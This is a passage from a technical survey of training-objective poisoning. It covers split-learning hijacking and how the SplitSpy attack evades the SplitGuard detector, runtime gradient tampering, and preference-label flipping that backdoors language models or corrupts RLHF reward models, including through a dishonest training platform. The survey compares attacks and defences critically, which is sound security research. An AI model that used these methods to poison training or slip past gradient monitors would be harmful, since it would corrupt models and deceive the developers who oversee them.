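Clients in split learning do not have the whole network and rely on the server to report its accuracy, so the server can hide that the model is not learning the main task and keep training going for as long as the attack needs. Label-protected training does not solve this, because the server can train a dummy network on the side and send its outputs to the client's last layers, so that the client computes a loss that falls as it should. The client computes this loss correctly, but its first layers receive their gradient only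 from the discriminator.

Adding its own loss term does not help the client much either. Pasquini and colleagues tested a privacy penalty that lowers the statistical dependence between x and z, which the client can compute without the server. On MNIST, a weight of 100 did not hinder the attack. Larger weights, up to 10,000, did hinder it, but they would also have kept an honest model from learning its task. The server could overcome even these by multiplying its own loss by 25.

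The substituted loss contains no labels, and two detectors, SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer, look for signs of this. Fu and colleagues built a version of the attack, SplitSpy, that evades SplitGuard. Most experiments on hijacking use small image datasets, but *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the attack as a threat to organisations that adapt language models through split learning.

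### Backdoors planted by the server

Planting a backdoor is harder for a malicious server than stealing data, because the server cannot put a trigger on the client's images and the finished model must also perform the main task.

Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, made an early attempt. Their server ran a surrogate client on its own poisoned data and trained on the sum

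α × (honest client's loss) + (1 − α) × (surrogate's loss)

This resembles the sum in a blind backdoor, but it mostly failed. The attack success rate exceeded 90% in some cases with a small network on MNIST, but it was close to zero in nearly all cases with ResNet9, a larger network, even though the trigger was a large 8-by-8-pixel pattern. Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning is highly resistant to such attacks.

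The formula suggests a narrower explanation. The surrogate's loss does not depend on anything the honest client computes, so if the server differentiates the sum in the ordinary way, the client receives only its usual gradient multiplied by α. The hidden task changes the server's layers and affects the client only through the later gradients those layers produce. The backdoor can then work only if the client's layers happen to preserve the trigger, which is more likely when there are few of them. As expected, the attack weakened in the experiments as the client held more layers.

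Later attacks use hijacking to train the client's layers to recognise the trigger. *How to Backdoor Split Learning* (2023) trains a shadow model on the server that encodes triggered and clean inputs differently, then steers the client's layers towards it. *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divides a similar attack into three stages. First, the server trains honestly with the clients and uses its own layers, which contain much of what the model has learned, to help train the shadow model on a small dataset. It then tunes the shadow model and its own layers together, without the clients. Finally, it sends the clients gradients that combine a discriminator's loss with the main loss. Plain hijacking would make the client's layers lose what they had learned, and the sudden drop in accuracy might expose the attack.

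Yu and colleagues reported attack success rates of 92.8% on MNIST with 500 of the attacker's own images, 97.4% on Fashion-MNIST with 750, and 91.8% on CIFAR-10 with 2,500. They also reported limited impact on the main task. Xi, Peng and Tang (2025), in *IBAS*, got much worse results when they repeated the attack. Xi, Peng and Tang's own method first trains a "parrot" model that imitates the client's layers. The server then replaces one client output in each batch of 32 with the parrot's output for a triggered image, and changes the label to the target class. They compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, where split learning without an attack reached 87.2% accuracy. The figures below are for the BadNets trigger.

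| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data poisoning | 86.2% | 99.1% |
| Surrogate client | 80.4% | 11.9% |
| Shadow model and discriminator | 38.7% | 83.8% |
| Replaced outputs | 86.2% | 96.9% |

With another trigger, which slightly warps the image, the shadow-model attack had 10% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. A model that assigned every image to the target class would get the same scores, so the attack broke the model instead of planting a usable backdoor. Each team had an interest in its own method, and the attack may be sensitive to settings that Xi and colleagues did not match. But their result for the surrogate client agrees with its inventors' findings. On this evidence, a server can plant a backdoor without harming the main task, though hijacking may be a poor way to do it.

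### When the client computes the loss

In label-protected training, a dishonest client can attack the server. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) propose a defence against this in *SafeSplit*. They call the arrangement U-shaped because the data starts and ends with the client. In one of their networks, the client's two parts contain 14,666 of about 11.2 million parameters. The server trains the rest on gradients that start from a loss the client computes.

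Unlike a malicious server, this attacker holds inputs and labels, so it can add triggers directly, and it can use any loss it likes. Rieger and colleagues also assume that it knows the server's defence and can include the defence's measurements in its loss, much as the blind backdoor includes an evasion loss. But it controls the gradient only during its own turns. Honest clients train the model in between and may partly undo the backdoor, though they also start from the poisoned layers and pass them on.

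Rieger and colleagues consider clients more likely than the server to attack, because a server's operator is identifiable and has a reputation to protect, while clients are often anonymous devices. That is plausible for a network of phones, but less so for a few hospitals that know each other and hire an outside server operator.

Clients can also alter gradients without changing the loss. *Pigeon-SL* (2025) considers clients that tamper with the gradients they receive before updating their own layers, which the next client then inherits. Pasquini and colleagues describe a subtler attack, in which a dishonest client tries to generate typical examples of a class that only other clients hold, using the shared model to judge its attempts. Normally the server would update its layers on these attempts, making the model less useful for judging them. The client therefore multiplies its gradient by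 0.00001 before sending it, so that the server's layers barely change. It then multiplies the gradient that comes back by 100,000, which restores the original size exactly because each step of the calculation is proportional to the one before. The attack worked on MNIST and on a set of face photographs, with one dishonest client among eleven. A server might notice such tiny gradients, but examples that the model already classifies confidently also produce small ones.

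### Tampering between the gradient and the update

When one organisation trains a whole model on its own machines, the gradient still passes through software between the loss calculation and the optimizer. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026) presents AiSPY, an attack that acts at this point. The training script, the loss function and the optimizer can all contain no malicious code, because the malicious code is in an extension to the runtime, the software that carries out the model's calculations on particular hardware. Organisations install such extensions to make training faster.

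The attack requires an extension that can read and change training data and gradients in memory, after the program has computed the gradient and before the optimizer applies it. ONNX Runtime, the main system in the study, gives extensions this broad access, while other runtimes give less. An outside accomplice, or the attacker acting in a second role, must also add at least one poisoned example to the training data. This example carries a trigger, the attacker's label and a hidden mark that the extension can recognise. The extension needs no advance knowledge of the victim's model or dataset.

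One poisoned example among tens of thousands normally has almost no effect. When the extension detects the mark, it repeats the example in many later batches and multiplies the gradient on those batches by five. The enlarged gradients are still smaller than the largest unaltered ones, so a simple size check would miss them.

The researchers tested the attack on ResNet18 with two triggers, a visible white patch and a barely visible warping of the image. The table gives the attack success rate with a single poisoned example, before and after tampering.

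| Dataset | White patch | Warping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% → 97.2% | 3.2% → 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% → 94.7% | 1.2% → 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% → 92.9% | 1.2% → 92.0% |

The paper's introduction reports a success rate of over 97% on all three datasets, but these results support that figure only for CIFAR-10. The effect on the other two is still very large, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

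Other details are less convincing. One image among CIFAR-10's 50,000 is 0.002% of the training data, so 200 repetitions and a factor of five would raise its effective share to 2%, not from 0.02% to 20% as the paper reports. The comparison attacks also look weak at higher poisoning rates. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned and no tampering, the white patch succeeded only 68.7% of the time, whereas Xi and colleagues, using a different set-up, measured 99.1% for ordinary data poisoning with the same kind of trigger. The study may therefore overstate how much tampering adds when the attacker can poison many examples. This matters less for a single poisoned example, which would be expected to fail without tampering.

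### Is a changed gradient a changed objective?

AiSPY does not change the written loss, so it may not count as objective poisoning. It could instead be described as data poisoning with an amplifier, because the poisoned example is in the stored dataset, and if the owner removed that example, the extension would have nothing to amplify.

The argument for calling it objective poisoning starts from the optimizer. Two training runs that begin with the same weights and receive the same gradient at every step produce the same model, whatever their loss code looks like. Multiplying a gradient by five has the same effect as multiplying the loss by five, and repeating an example has the same effect as giving it more weight. The tampered run therefore behaves roughly as if its loss were

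(loss on the ordinary data) + (a large weight) × (loss on the marked example)

which is again a weighted sum of a main and a hidden loss. This can be called the effective objective, meaning the loss whose gradient the updates actually follow. It would be odd to say that an attacker who writes this sum into the loss code has poisoned the objective, but that one who produces the same updates a moment later has not. The label-protected hijacking attack makes the point more strongly. The client's written loss is honest and falls steadily, yet it has no influence on the first layers.

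An effective objective need not exist. An attacker who can set the gradient freely can choose a different vector at every point in the parameter space, and most such choices are not the gradient of any loss. If a smooth loss has two parameters x and y and gradient (g₁, g₂), then g₁ must change with y at the same rate as g₂ changes with x, because both rates are the same second derivative of the loss.

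Take the honest loss ½(x² + y²), whose gradient is (x, y), and let an attacker replace that gradient with

(x − cy, y + cx)

The first component changes with y at the rate −c, and the second changes with x at the rate c. These rates are equal only if c is zero. A loss with the altered gradient would also have to rise by 2πc over one trip around the circle of radius 1 and still return to its starting value.

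Such a gradient can make training diverge, even though it does not move the model towards any goal of the attacker's. From (1, 0), with a learning rate of 0.1, an unaltered step leads to (0.9, 0), which is closer to the minimum. With c = 5, the altered step leads to (0.9, −0.5), about 1.03 from the minimum, and each further step increases the distance by another 3%. With c = 1, the model still reaches the minimum, but slightly more slowly.

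The hijacking attack is similar because the server retrains the discriminator in every round, which changes the client's loss. In a minimal example, the client adjusts x to lower xy, while the discriminator adjusts y to lower −xy. Their combined gradient is (y, −x), which again belongs to no single loss. But in any one round the discriminator is fixed and the client's layers follow the gradient of a definite loss that the server chose, so an effective objective exists for that round.

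GradLock, the attack from the previous section that sets some gradient entries to zero, is a milder case. The parameters whose entries are zeroed never change, so updates to the others still follow the original loss with the frozen values filled in. Over all the parameters, though, a gradient with some entries zeroed is generally not the gradient of any loss.

These cases limit how useful the notion of an effective objective is. It is uninformative at a single step, because any vector v is the gradient of the loss v·θ. It becomes informative only when one loss accounts for the updates over many steps. The lack of such a loss does not indicate an attack, because many legitimate training programs clip gradients (shorten those above a set length), which usually destroys the equality of rates too.

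Objective poisoning is therefore better defined by its departure from the agreed training procedure than by an effective objective, which describes only some attacks. By this definition, AiSPY is objective poisoning. It is also data poisoning, because it needs both the marked example and the altered gradient. An auditor who recomputed the agreed gradient, with any agreed clipping, on the batches that the owner's data loader supplied would expose both AiSPY and the rotating gradient. A search for the attacker's hidden task could succeed only against AiSPY, because the rotating gradient has no hidden task.

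## Poisoned rewards and preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often train language models on a learned objective. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to predict which one they will prefer. An attacker who influences those comparisons can change the objective without editing the loss code or tampering with any gradient.

### How comparisons become an objective

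Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, and then proceeds in two stages. In the first, annotators read a prompt q with two answers and mark the better one. The developer uses these labels to train a reward model r, which gives every answer a score. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

−log s(r(q, a) − r(q, b))

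where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability that a person prefers a. If a scores two points more than b, this probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If a scores two points less, the loss is 2.13.

In the second stage, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. Training adjusts the language model's answer probabilities π to maximise the average of

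r(q, a) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far π has drifted from the probabilities π₀ of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible solution is

π(a|q) = π₀(a|q) × e^(r(q, a)/β) / Z(q)

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula shows how much harm a wrong reward can do. Suppose that all answers deserve the same reward, but an attacker has raised the reward of one answer by 1, and the starting model gives that answer 1% of the time. With β = 1, its probability rises to only 2.7%. With β = 0.1, it rises to more than 99%.

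Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

r(q, a) = β log(π(a|q)/π₀(a|q)) + β log Z(q)

When this replaces r in the reward model's loss, Z(q) cancels, because both answers have the same prompt. What remains is a loss for the language model itself:

−log s(β log(π(a|q)/π₀(a|q)) − β log(π(b|q)/π₀(b|q)))

DPO minimises this loss directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

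Flipping a preference label, so that the rejected answer counts as the preferred one, poisons the data in the first stage of RLHF. It also poisons the objective in the second stage, as the first section explained. DPO has no second stage, so flipping a label there poisons only the data.

### Why the effect of a flip is predictable

An attacker can calculate exactly what a flip does if the scores depend linearly on the parameters. Let t be the parameters and x the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, where features are fixed numbers that describe an answer. The gap between the scores is then x·t, the loss is −log s(x·t), and its gradient is

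−s(−x·t) x

Flipping the label replaces x with −x, which gives the gradient

s(x·t) x

The flip has therefore changed the gradient by

(s(x·t) + s(−x·t)) x = x

because s(u) and s(−u) always add up to one. With a single feature and x = 2, for example, the flip changes the gradient from −1 to 1 at t = 0, and from −0.24 to 1.76 at t = 1. The difference is 2 both times.

Each flip adds a small hidden loss, x·t, to the honest one. The gradient of the hidden loss is constant, like the attacker's shift in the one-parameter example in the first section.

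Suppose that ten people compare the same two answers, with x = 1, and eight of them prefer the first. Training settles where s(t) = 0.8, at t ≈ 1.39. An attacker who wants the two answers to score equally needs training to settle at t = 0. With the original labels, the gradient there is −8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = −3. Flipping one of the eight labels adds 1, so three flips bring the gradient to zero and leave five votes for each answer.

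Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, used this property to attack DPO. They study log-linear models, in which an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. For these models, x is β times the difference in features, and t is the change in the parameters since the start of training. The attacker chooses target parameters, computes the gradient there on the unaltered labels, and looks for labels to alter so that the resulting shifts cancel it. The loss includes a penalty that gives it a single minimum, so training on the altered labels must end at the target.

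Finding the smallest such set of labels is hard in general, since it resembles choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Yang and colleagues offer one algorithm that searches for the smallest set but becomes slow as the dataset grows, and a much faster one that repeatedly picks the label whose shift best matches the shift still needed. They also prove that if no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so an attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips to cancel a gradient of length G.

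They tested the algorithms on comparisons derived from Reddit votes, using features from a small language model without training it further. In one test they secretly chose seven of 50 labels, computed the target that flipping them would produce, and ran the algorithms to find the seven. Both found them, the slow one in 0.69 seconds and the fast one in 0.00014 seconds. Retraining on the flipped labels moved the model's answer probabilities 0.224 away from those of a clean model, while models trained on recovered flips were about 0.012 from their targets.

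This is a test of the mathematics more than of a realistic attack. A solution always existed because the researchers built each target by flipping labels. Seven of 50 labels is also a large share, and the model only assigned probabilities to existing answers. The distance to the target is weak evidence because it barely changed in runs where the algorithms found the wrong labels.

In a neural network, the gradient shift caused by flipping a preference label depends on the current parameters. The attacker can still compute the shift at the target parameters, but training is not guaranteed to reach them. In RLHF, the shift is constant if the reward model is linear, and its effect on the language model depends on the reinforcement learning stage that follows.

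### The cheapest set of flips

Different sets of flips can produce the same model because only the sum of the shifts matters. If two comparisons have x = 1 and a third has x = 2, flipping the third has the same effect as flipping the other two. An attacker can find more of these equivalent sets when there are more comparisons per feature.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses this redundancy to reduce the number of labels that existing attacks need to flip. Its method takes the labels from a known attack and solves a convex optimisation problem to find the fewest flips that would produce the same reward model. The paper also derives upper and lower bounds on that minimum. In theory, attacking a reward model with more features requires more flips, as long as training leaves the features fixed.

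They started with an attack that flips 5% of the preference labels to make a model's answers longer, and trained three language models with DPO on two large datasets. The last column gives the average increase in answer length with the original attack and with fewer flips.

| Dataset | Model | Flips saved | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% → 40% |
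| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% → 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% → 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% → 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% → 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% → 127% |

On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, the method saved nothing because the models had more features than training examples. The larger dataset allowed larger savings, as the theory predicts, but the attack was also weaker there. It lost half its effect with Phi-3.5-mini, while the declines for the two Llama models were within the variation between runs. The theory assumes fixed features and allows fractional label changes, whereas the experiments trained the whole model and flipped whole labels.

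### Attacks on reward models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied an attacker who flips labels to promote or demote a target answer. Their simplest way to promote the target is to flip the comparisons whose losing answer most resembles it. They measured success as the share of other answers that score no higher than the target.

In the most extreme case, the attack achieved 100% success by flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90 of about 30,000 comparisons on harmlessness. These comparisons were used to train a reward model based on LLaMA-7B. The target was the answer that a clean model scored lowest, and the attack made it score highest. The experiment was run only once because of the computation it required, and the dataset was unusually easy to attack. It contains few distinct prompts and many identical answers, so an attacker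 can flip a large share of the comparisons that involve the target.

The corrupted reward also affected the second stage. The researchers randomly picked an answer that the language model would otherwise have chosen less than 1% of the time. After RLHF, the model chose it 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

Other kinds of data were harder to poison. In three simulated robot tasks, flipping 10% of the labels promoted the target with about 90% success in one and just over 50% in the other two. In a product-recommendation dataset, flipping 5% was enough for complete success against a neural network, but complete success against a linear model took 10%.

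An attacker can add new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. They had another language model rewrite good answers to include the mention, and added comparisons in which the rewritten answer won. They also added comparisons in which an answer with the opposite sentiment lost. These additions made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another.

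On the second dataset, a clean reward model scored the rewritten answer above the original good answer in 22% of cases, and a poisoned one did so in 88%. On the first dataset, the figures were 65% and 90%. The attack therefore changed much less on the first dataset than the 90% alone suggests, since the clean model already favoured the rewritten answers.

For the second stage, Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simple method called best-of-N. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on those picked answers. In most experiments, one round at least doubled the frequency of the mentions the attacker wanted, and further rounds generally raised it again. The attack also benefited from having the poisoned answers in the data that first trained the language model to answer prompts. Best-of-N can only reinforce an answer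 that the model sometimes produces, which may explain why the attack was less effective when the language model and the reward model were trained on separate data.

### Attacks on direct preference optimization

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, planted a backdoor in three language models of about seven billion parameters. They added a trigger to the end of some prompts and flipped the labels, so the models learned to give harmful answers when the trigger was present. The training data were 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness.

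Poisoning was much more effective when the comparisons were selected than when they were chosen at random. The researchers trained a model on clean data, then poisoned the comparisons on which it favoured the preferred answer most strongly. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) gave a rating of 3.42 when they were selected this way and 2.26 when they were chosen at random. Random selection needed 4% of the data to reach 3.43.

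The paper concludes that DPO is more vulnerable than two-stage RLHF, because its attack needed only 0.5% poisoned data, while earlier work needed 4% or more to plant a backdoor through two-stage RLHF. But DPO also needed about 4% when the comparisons were selected at random, so the reduction comes from choosing them well. A similar selection method had not helped in earlier attacks on two-stage RLHF. Selection also requires the attacker to train a model on the clean data, preferably the victim's own model, since the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models.

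The attack was much less efficient without a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels to make a model more harmful in general, even when they selected which labels to flip, and they consider this impractical. Wu and colleagues needed far fewer flips because their attacker promoted a single answer. How much poison an attack needs therefore depends heavily on how narrow its goal is. It also depends on β, since smaller values made the DPO backdoor stronger, as the formula for the best solution suggests.

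### A dishonest training platform

Many developers run RLHF with other people's software or services. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), the attacker is the platform. When a developer uploads comparisons, a classifier hidden in the platform checks them for a topic that interests the attacker. The platform then flips some or all of the labels on any matching comparisons before it trains the reward model, while customers whose data doesn't include the topic get normal results.

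The classifier flagged hate speech in a quarter of the experiment's 6,192 comparisons. The owner wanted to reduce hate speech, and the platform worked against that goal. Flipping the labels on all the flagged comparisons lowered the accuracy of two small reward models, from 65.7% to 59.1% and from 66.7% to 63.4%. Flipping only a quarter of those labels, about 6% of the dataset, lowered accuracy by 2.1 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively.

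Entezami and Naseh then trained three versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and scored their answers with a clean reward model. The scores generally fell, but the pattern varied between models, and the largest version's answers scored close to zero. The results show that the attack changed the models' behaviour, but they do not include a success rate and give little indication of how much more hate speech the models would write.

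Unlike the others, this attack can leave the owner's copy of the comparisons clean. It changes the objectives of both the reward model and the language model, and an auditor who recomputed the reward model's loss from the owner's copy would find a mismatch. A dishonest platform could instead alter the finished reward model or the gradients, since it runs all the code.

### Changing the reward directly

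In other kinds of reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward as a number, and an attacker may be able to change that number before it reaches the learner. Suppose a program chooses repeatedly between two actions with average rewards of 1 and 0.6. An attacker who subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the program chooses the first will teach it to prefer the second.

Jun and colleagues showed in 2018 that such changes can steer learners in this simple setting, and Yang and colleagues review the work that followed. Researchers have extended reward poisoning to deep reinforcement learning, multi-agent learning and federated learning. Some attacks work even when the attacker has to learn how the environment behaves by observing it. An attacker who changes numerical rewards has finer control than one who flips preferences, because a preference label has only two values and affects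 the language model indirectly.

### How well defences have worked

Ordinary accuracy tests do little to reveal a well-aimed attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted about 72% of human preferences on clean comparisons, with or without poisoned training data. Wu and colleagues also found minimal loss of accuracy in their language-model experiment.

They tested several existing defences. A spectral defence removes examples that stand out in the model's internal representation or in the input features. A loss-based defence trains a model, removes the examples with the highest loss and trains again. ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically. None of the three had a significant effect on the attack on the LLaMA-7B reward model, even with only 0.3% of the labels flipped. A fourth, Meta-Sift, needed too much compute to run on a model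 of that size. ALIBI did best elsewhere. On the recommendation data with 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion to about 40%.

The loss-based defence failed even though it removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had flipped, and a real defender would not know how many were flipped. Human disagreement is one likely reason. If a clean reward model predicts 72% of new comparisons correctly, it gets about 2,800 of 10,000 honest comparisons wrong. An attack on 0.3% of the 10,000 flips 30 comparisons, and this defence would remove only 45 examples to find them.

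Pathmanathan and colleagues tried similar filters against their DPO backdoor, with 5% of the data poisoned. The spectral method did not separate the poisoned comparisons from the clean ones. They also grouped the comparisons by the gradient of the model's last layer, because effective poisons in image datasets tend to form small, isolated groups early in training. Here the poisoned comparisons were spread across the large groups. The few groups that were mostly poison contained one to five comparisons, too few for removing them to matter.

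Removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss also missed most of the poison. Removing those with the lowest loss worked better and caught about 60% of the poison that the attacker had selected with a clean model. This fits the finding in the first section that models often learn backdoor examples unusually fast. But if this filter also removed 10% of the data, about seven in ten of the comparisons it removed were unpoisoned. It also failed against poison that was chosen randomly or selected by its gradient.

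Better control over who labels the data may be more useful than searching for bad labels afterwards. Wu and colleagues point to a dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest ones could poison nearly 6% of it. They recommend using many annotators, giving each a small share of the work, and taking a majority vote on every comparison. They did not test these measures, and the measures would not stop a platform from flipping labels after the vote.

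### What a gradient monitor would see

In the second stage of RLHF, a gradient monitor may find nothing wrong because nothing is wrong with the gradients. In its basic form, the update for an answer a is proportional to

(r(q, a) − baseline) × (gradient of log π(a|q))

where the baseline is a typical reward for the prompt. A corrupted reward model changes only the number in the first bracket. The training code is honest, and an auditor who recomputed the gradient with the same reward model would get the same result. There is also no separate hidden task whose gradient might point in an unusual direction. If the attacker has changed the rewards only for answers that mention a certain company, the other answers keep their rewards, and their updates change only if the baseline for the prompt shifts.

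The best-of-N method leaves even less to detect, because the language model trains on its own highest-scoring answers with the usual text-prediction loss, and the poison affects only which answers it trains on. Comparing the run with a record of unpoisoned training might not help either, because in both the reward rises and the model drifts from its starting point.

This is inferred from how the method works, since the defence tests described above examined comparisons and not the second stage. A monitor could still detect an attack that made the reward rise unusually fast or produced very repetitive answers. A more direct check would be to score the same answers with a second reward model, fitted to comparisons from different annotators. If the two models' scores differed mainly on one topic, the developer would have a reason to inspect the labels for that topic.

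## Gradient tests for a substituted objective

A client in split learning cannot recompute the gradient it should have received, but it knows its own labels. A server that trains the agreed classifier sends gradients that depend on those labels, while the loss in the feature-space hijacking attack does not use labels. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) used this difference in *SplitGuard*, the first test for training hijacking. They note that clients in federated learning do not need such a test because they have the whole model and can measure its accuracy themselves.

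Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat. With the usual classification loss, the gradient at the network's final output is the predicted probability minus 1 if the label is "cat", and the predicted probability itself otherwise. If "cat" is correct, the correct label therefore gives −0.1 and a wrong one gives 0.9, which is nine times as large and has the opposite sign. In the hijacking attack, the gradient at the discriminator's final output is −D(f(x)), where D(f(x)) is the probability the discriminator gives the client's output. If that probability is 0.2, the gradient is −0.2 whatever the label.

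### SplitGuard

A client that uses SplitGuard occasionally sends a batch with random labels, called a fake batch. It stores the resulting gradients in a set F for comparison and does not use them to update its own layers. It randomly divides the set of gradients from ordinary batches, R, into two subsets, R₁ and R₂. Comparing R₁ with R₂ shows how much ordinary gradients differ by chance.

For any two sets A and B, let θ(A, B) be the angle between the sum of the gradients in A and the sum of those in B, and let d(A, B) be the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

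S = [θ(F, R) × d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) × d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε]

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The logistic function s then turns S into a score between 0 and 1:

score = s(αS)^β

The main experiments used α = 7 and β = 1, and treated scores below 0.9 as suspicious.

Suppose the fake gradients differ from the ordinary ones by an angle of 1 radian and by 0.8 in average length, while R₁ and R₂ differ by 0.2 radians and by 0.2 in average length. Then S = (0.8 − 0.04)/1 = 0.76, and the score is 0.995. If the server ignores the labels, the fake gradients should differ from the ordinary ones only by chance. If the angles and length differences are all 0.2, S is 0 and the score is 0.5.

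Erdoğan and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler check on CIFAR-10, in which the client trains a small classifier on its own outputs and measures the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy was 28.3% after honest training and 28.9% after the server had trained on random labels, so it did not distinguish the two cases.

SplitGuard did much better, but its success depended on how long the client waited. The researchers ran each experiment 100 times and stopped at the end of the first pass through the data. Under one rule, the client reported an attack as soon as the latest score fell below 0.9. Under a slower rule, the client averaged the scores in groups of five and reported an attack if most of the averages were below 0.9. Both rules detected every hijacked run. The table gives the time to detection as a share of the first pass.

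| Dataset | Latest score: false-positive rate | Latest score: time to detection | Majority of averages: false-positive rate | Majority of averages: time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the faster rule flagged nearly every run, honest or not. The test cannot work until the model has learned enough to give the right label a higher probability than a wrong one. Even after three passes, the CIFAR-100 model classified only 36.5% of test images correctly, compared with 98.7% for MNIST. In honest training, the angle between fake and ordinary gradients also exceeded the angle between R₁ and R₂ by much less on the CIFAR datasets (about 10 degrees) than on MNIST (about 60 degrees).

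Waiting for more scores reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more time. When the faster rule stopped the attack, the server had recovered little more than noise. When the slower rule stopped it, the reconstructed CIFAR images still lacked the distinguishing features of the originals, but the MNIST images were more accurate. The attack works faster on simple images, but the client can also decide early on them with few false alarms.

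The test has little effect on accuracy when training is honest. When about one batch in ten was fake, with all its labels randomised, accuracy after three passes through the data was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.2% in normal training. On MNIST it was slightly higher than normal. The test increased the time for one pass through CIFAR-10 by 22%, from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds. The client needs very little extra memory, because it can store running totals instead of every gradient.

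### How a server can recognise the test

The server also receives the fake batches and may be able to recognise them. An honest model reacts strongly to wrong labels only after it has learned to predict the right ones. By then, a server with such a model can use it to identify the wrong labels.

Erdoğan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested randomising fewer labels. If an MNIST model is 98% accurate and the client randomises four labels in a batch of 64, the expected accuracy on that batch is still 91.8%, a drop the server might not notice. But SplitSpy, Fu and colleagues' evasive version of the hijack, checks each example's label against the prediction of the server's honest model. It returns honest gradients for the examples that don't match and hijacking gradients for the rest, so the client still finds the difference it expects from an honest server.

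Fu and colleagues tested SplitSpy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA. SplitGuard gave ordinary hijacking low scores, but it scored SplitSpy in the same range as honest training, generally close to 1 after 150 training steps. Evading detection did not noticeably weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error of the reconstructed images was between 0.15 and 0.18 both for SplitSpy and for a hijack that nobody tried to detect, compared with 0.53 for a hijack that SplitGuard had stopped.

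The experiments also exposed a weakness in SplitGuard unrelated to evasion. SplitGuard treats every gradient from a fake batch as fake, even if the client randomised only a quarter of the labels. On CelebA, this caused some scores from honest training to fall into the range of scores from hijacked training. Sorting the gradients by example instead of by batch fixed the problem, but SplitSpy still evaded detection.

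Erdoğan and colleagues recommend label-protected training, so that the server cannot measure the model's accuracy. Fu and colleagues reply that a server can often infer the labels from the gradients that clients send. They cite an attack that inferred 97.5% of labels correctly after one pass, but describe no test that combines it with SplitSpy.

### Gradients Scrutinizer

Fu and colleagues concluded that a client should not interfere with training at all. Their own detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, only examines the gradients that the server returns, so the server has no fake batches to recognise. At each step, the client compares every pair of gradients in the batch by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It keeps the similarities of same-label pairs separate from those of different-label pairs, and computes three measures:

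- The set gap, G, is the average similarity of same-label pairs minus that of different-label pairs. It should be larger in honest training.
- The fitting error, E, measures how far the two averages stray from smooth quadratic curves over the course of training. Hijacking tends to produce larger errors, because training against a discriminator is less stable than training a classifier.
- The overlapping ratio, V, is the overlap between the two ranges of similarities divided by their combined extent, after the client has removed the most extreme values. It should be smaller in honest training.

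With the settings that Fu and colleagues chose, the detection score is

s(6 × (G^0.8 × E′ × V′ − 0.8))

where E′ = −log(9E + e⁻³) and V′ = −log(0.1V + e⁻¹). The client reports an attack if the score is below 0.49. Two invented cases show how the formula behaves.

| | Classes clearly separated | Classes barely separated |
|---|---|---|
| Set gap, G | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Fitting error, E | 0.01 | 0.05 |
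| Overlapping ratio, V | 0 | 0.8 |
| G^0.8 × E′ × V′ | 1.31 | 0.05 |
| Detection score | 0.95 | 0.01 |

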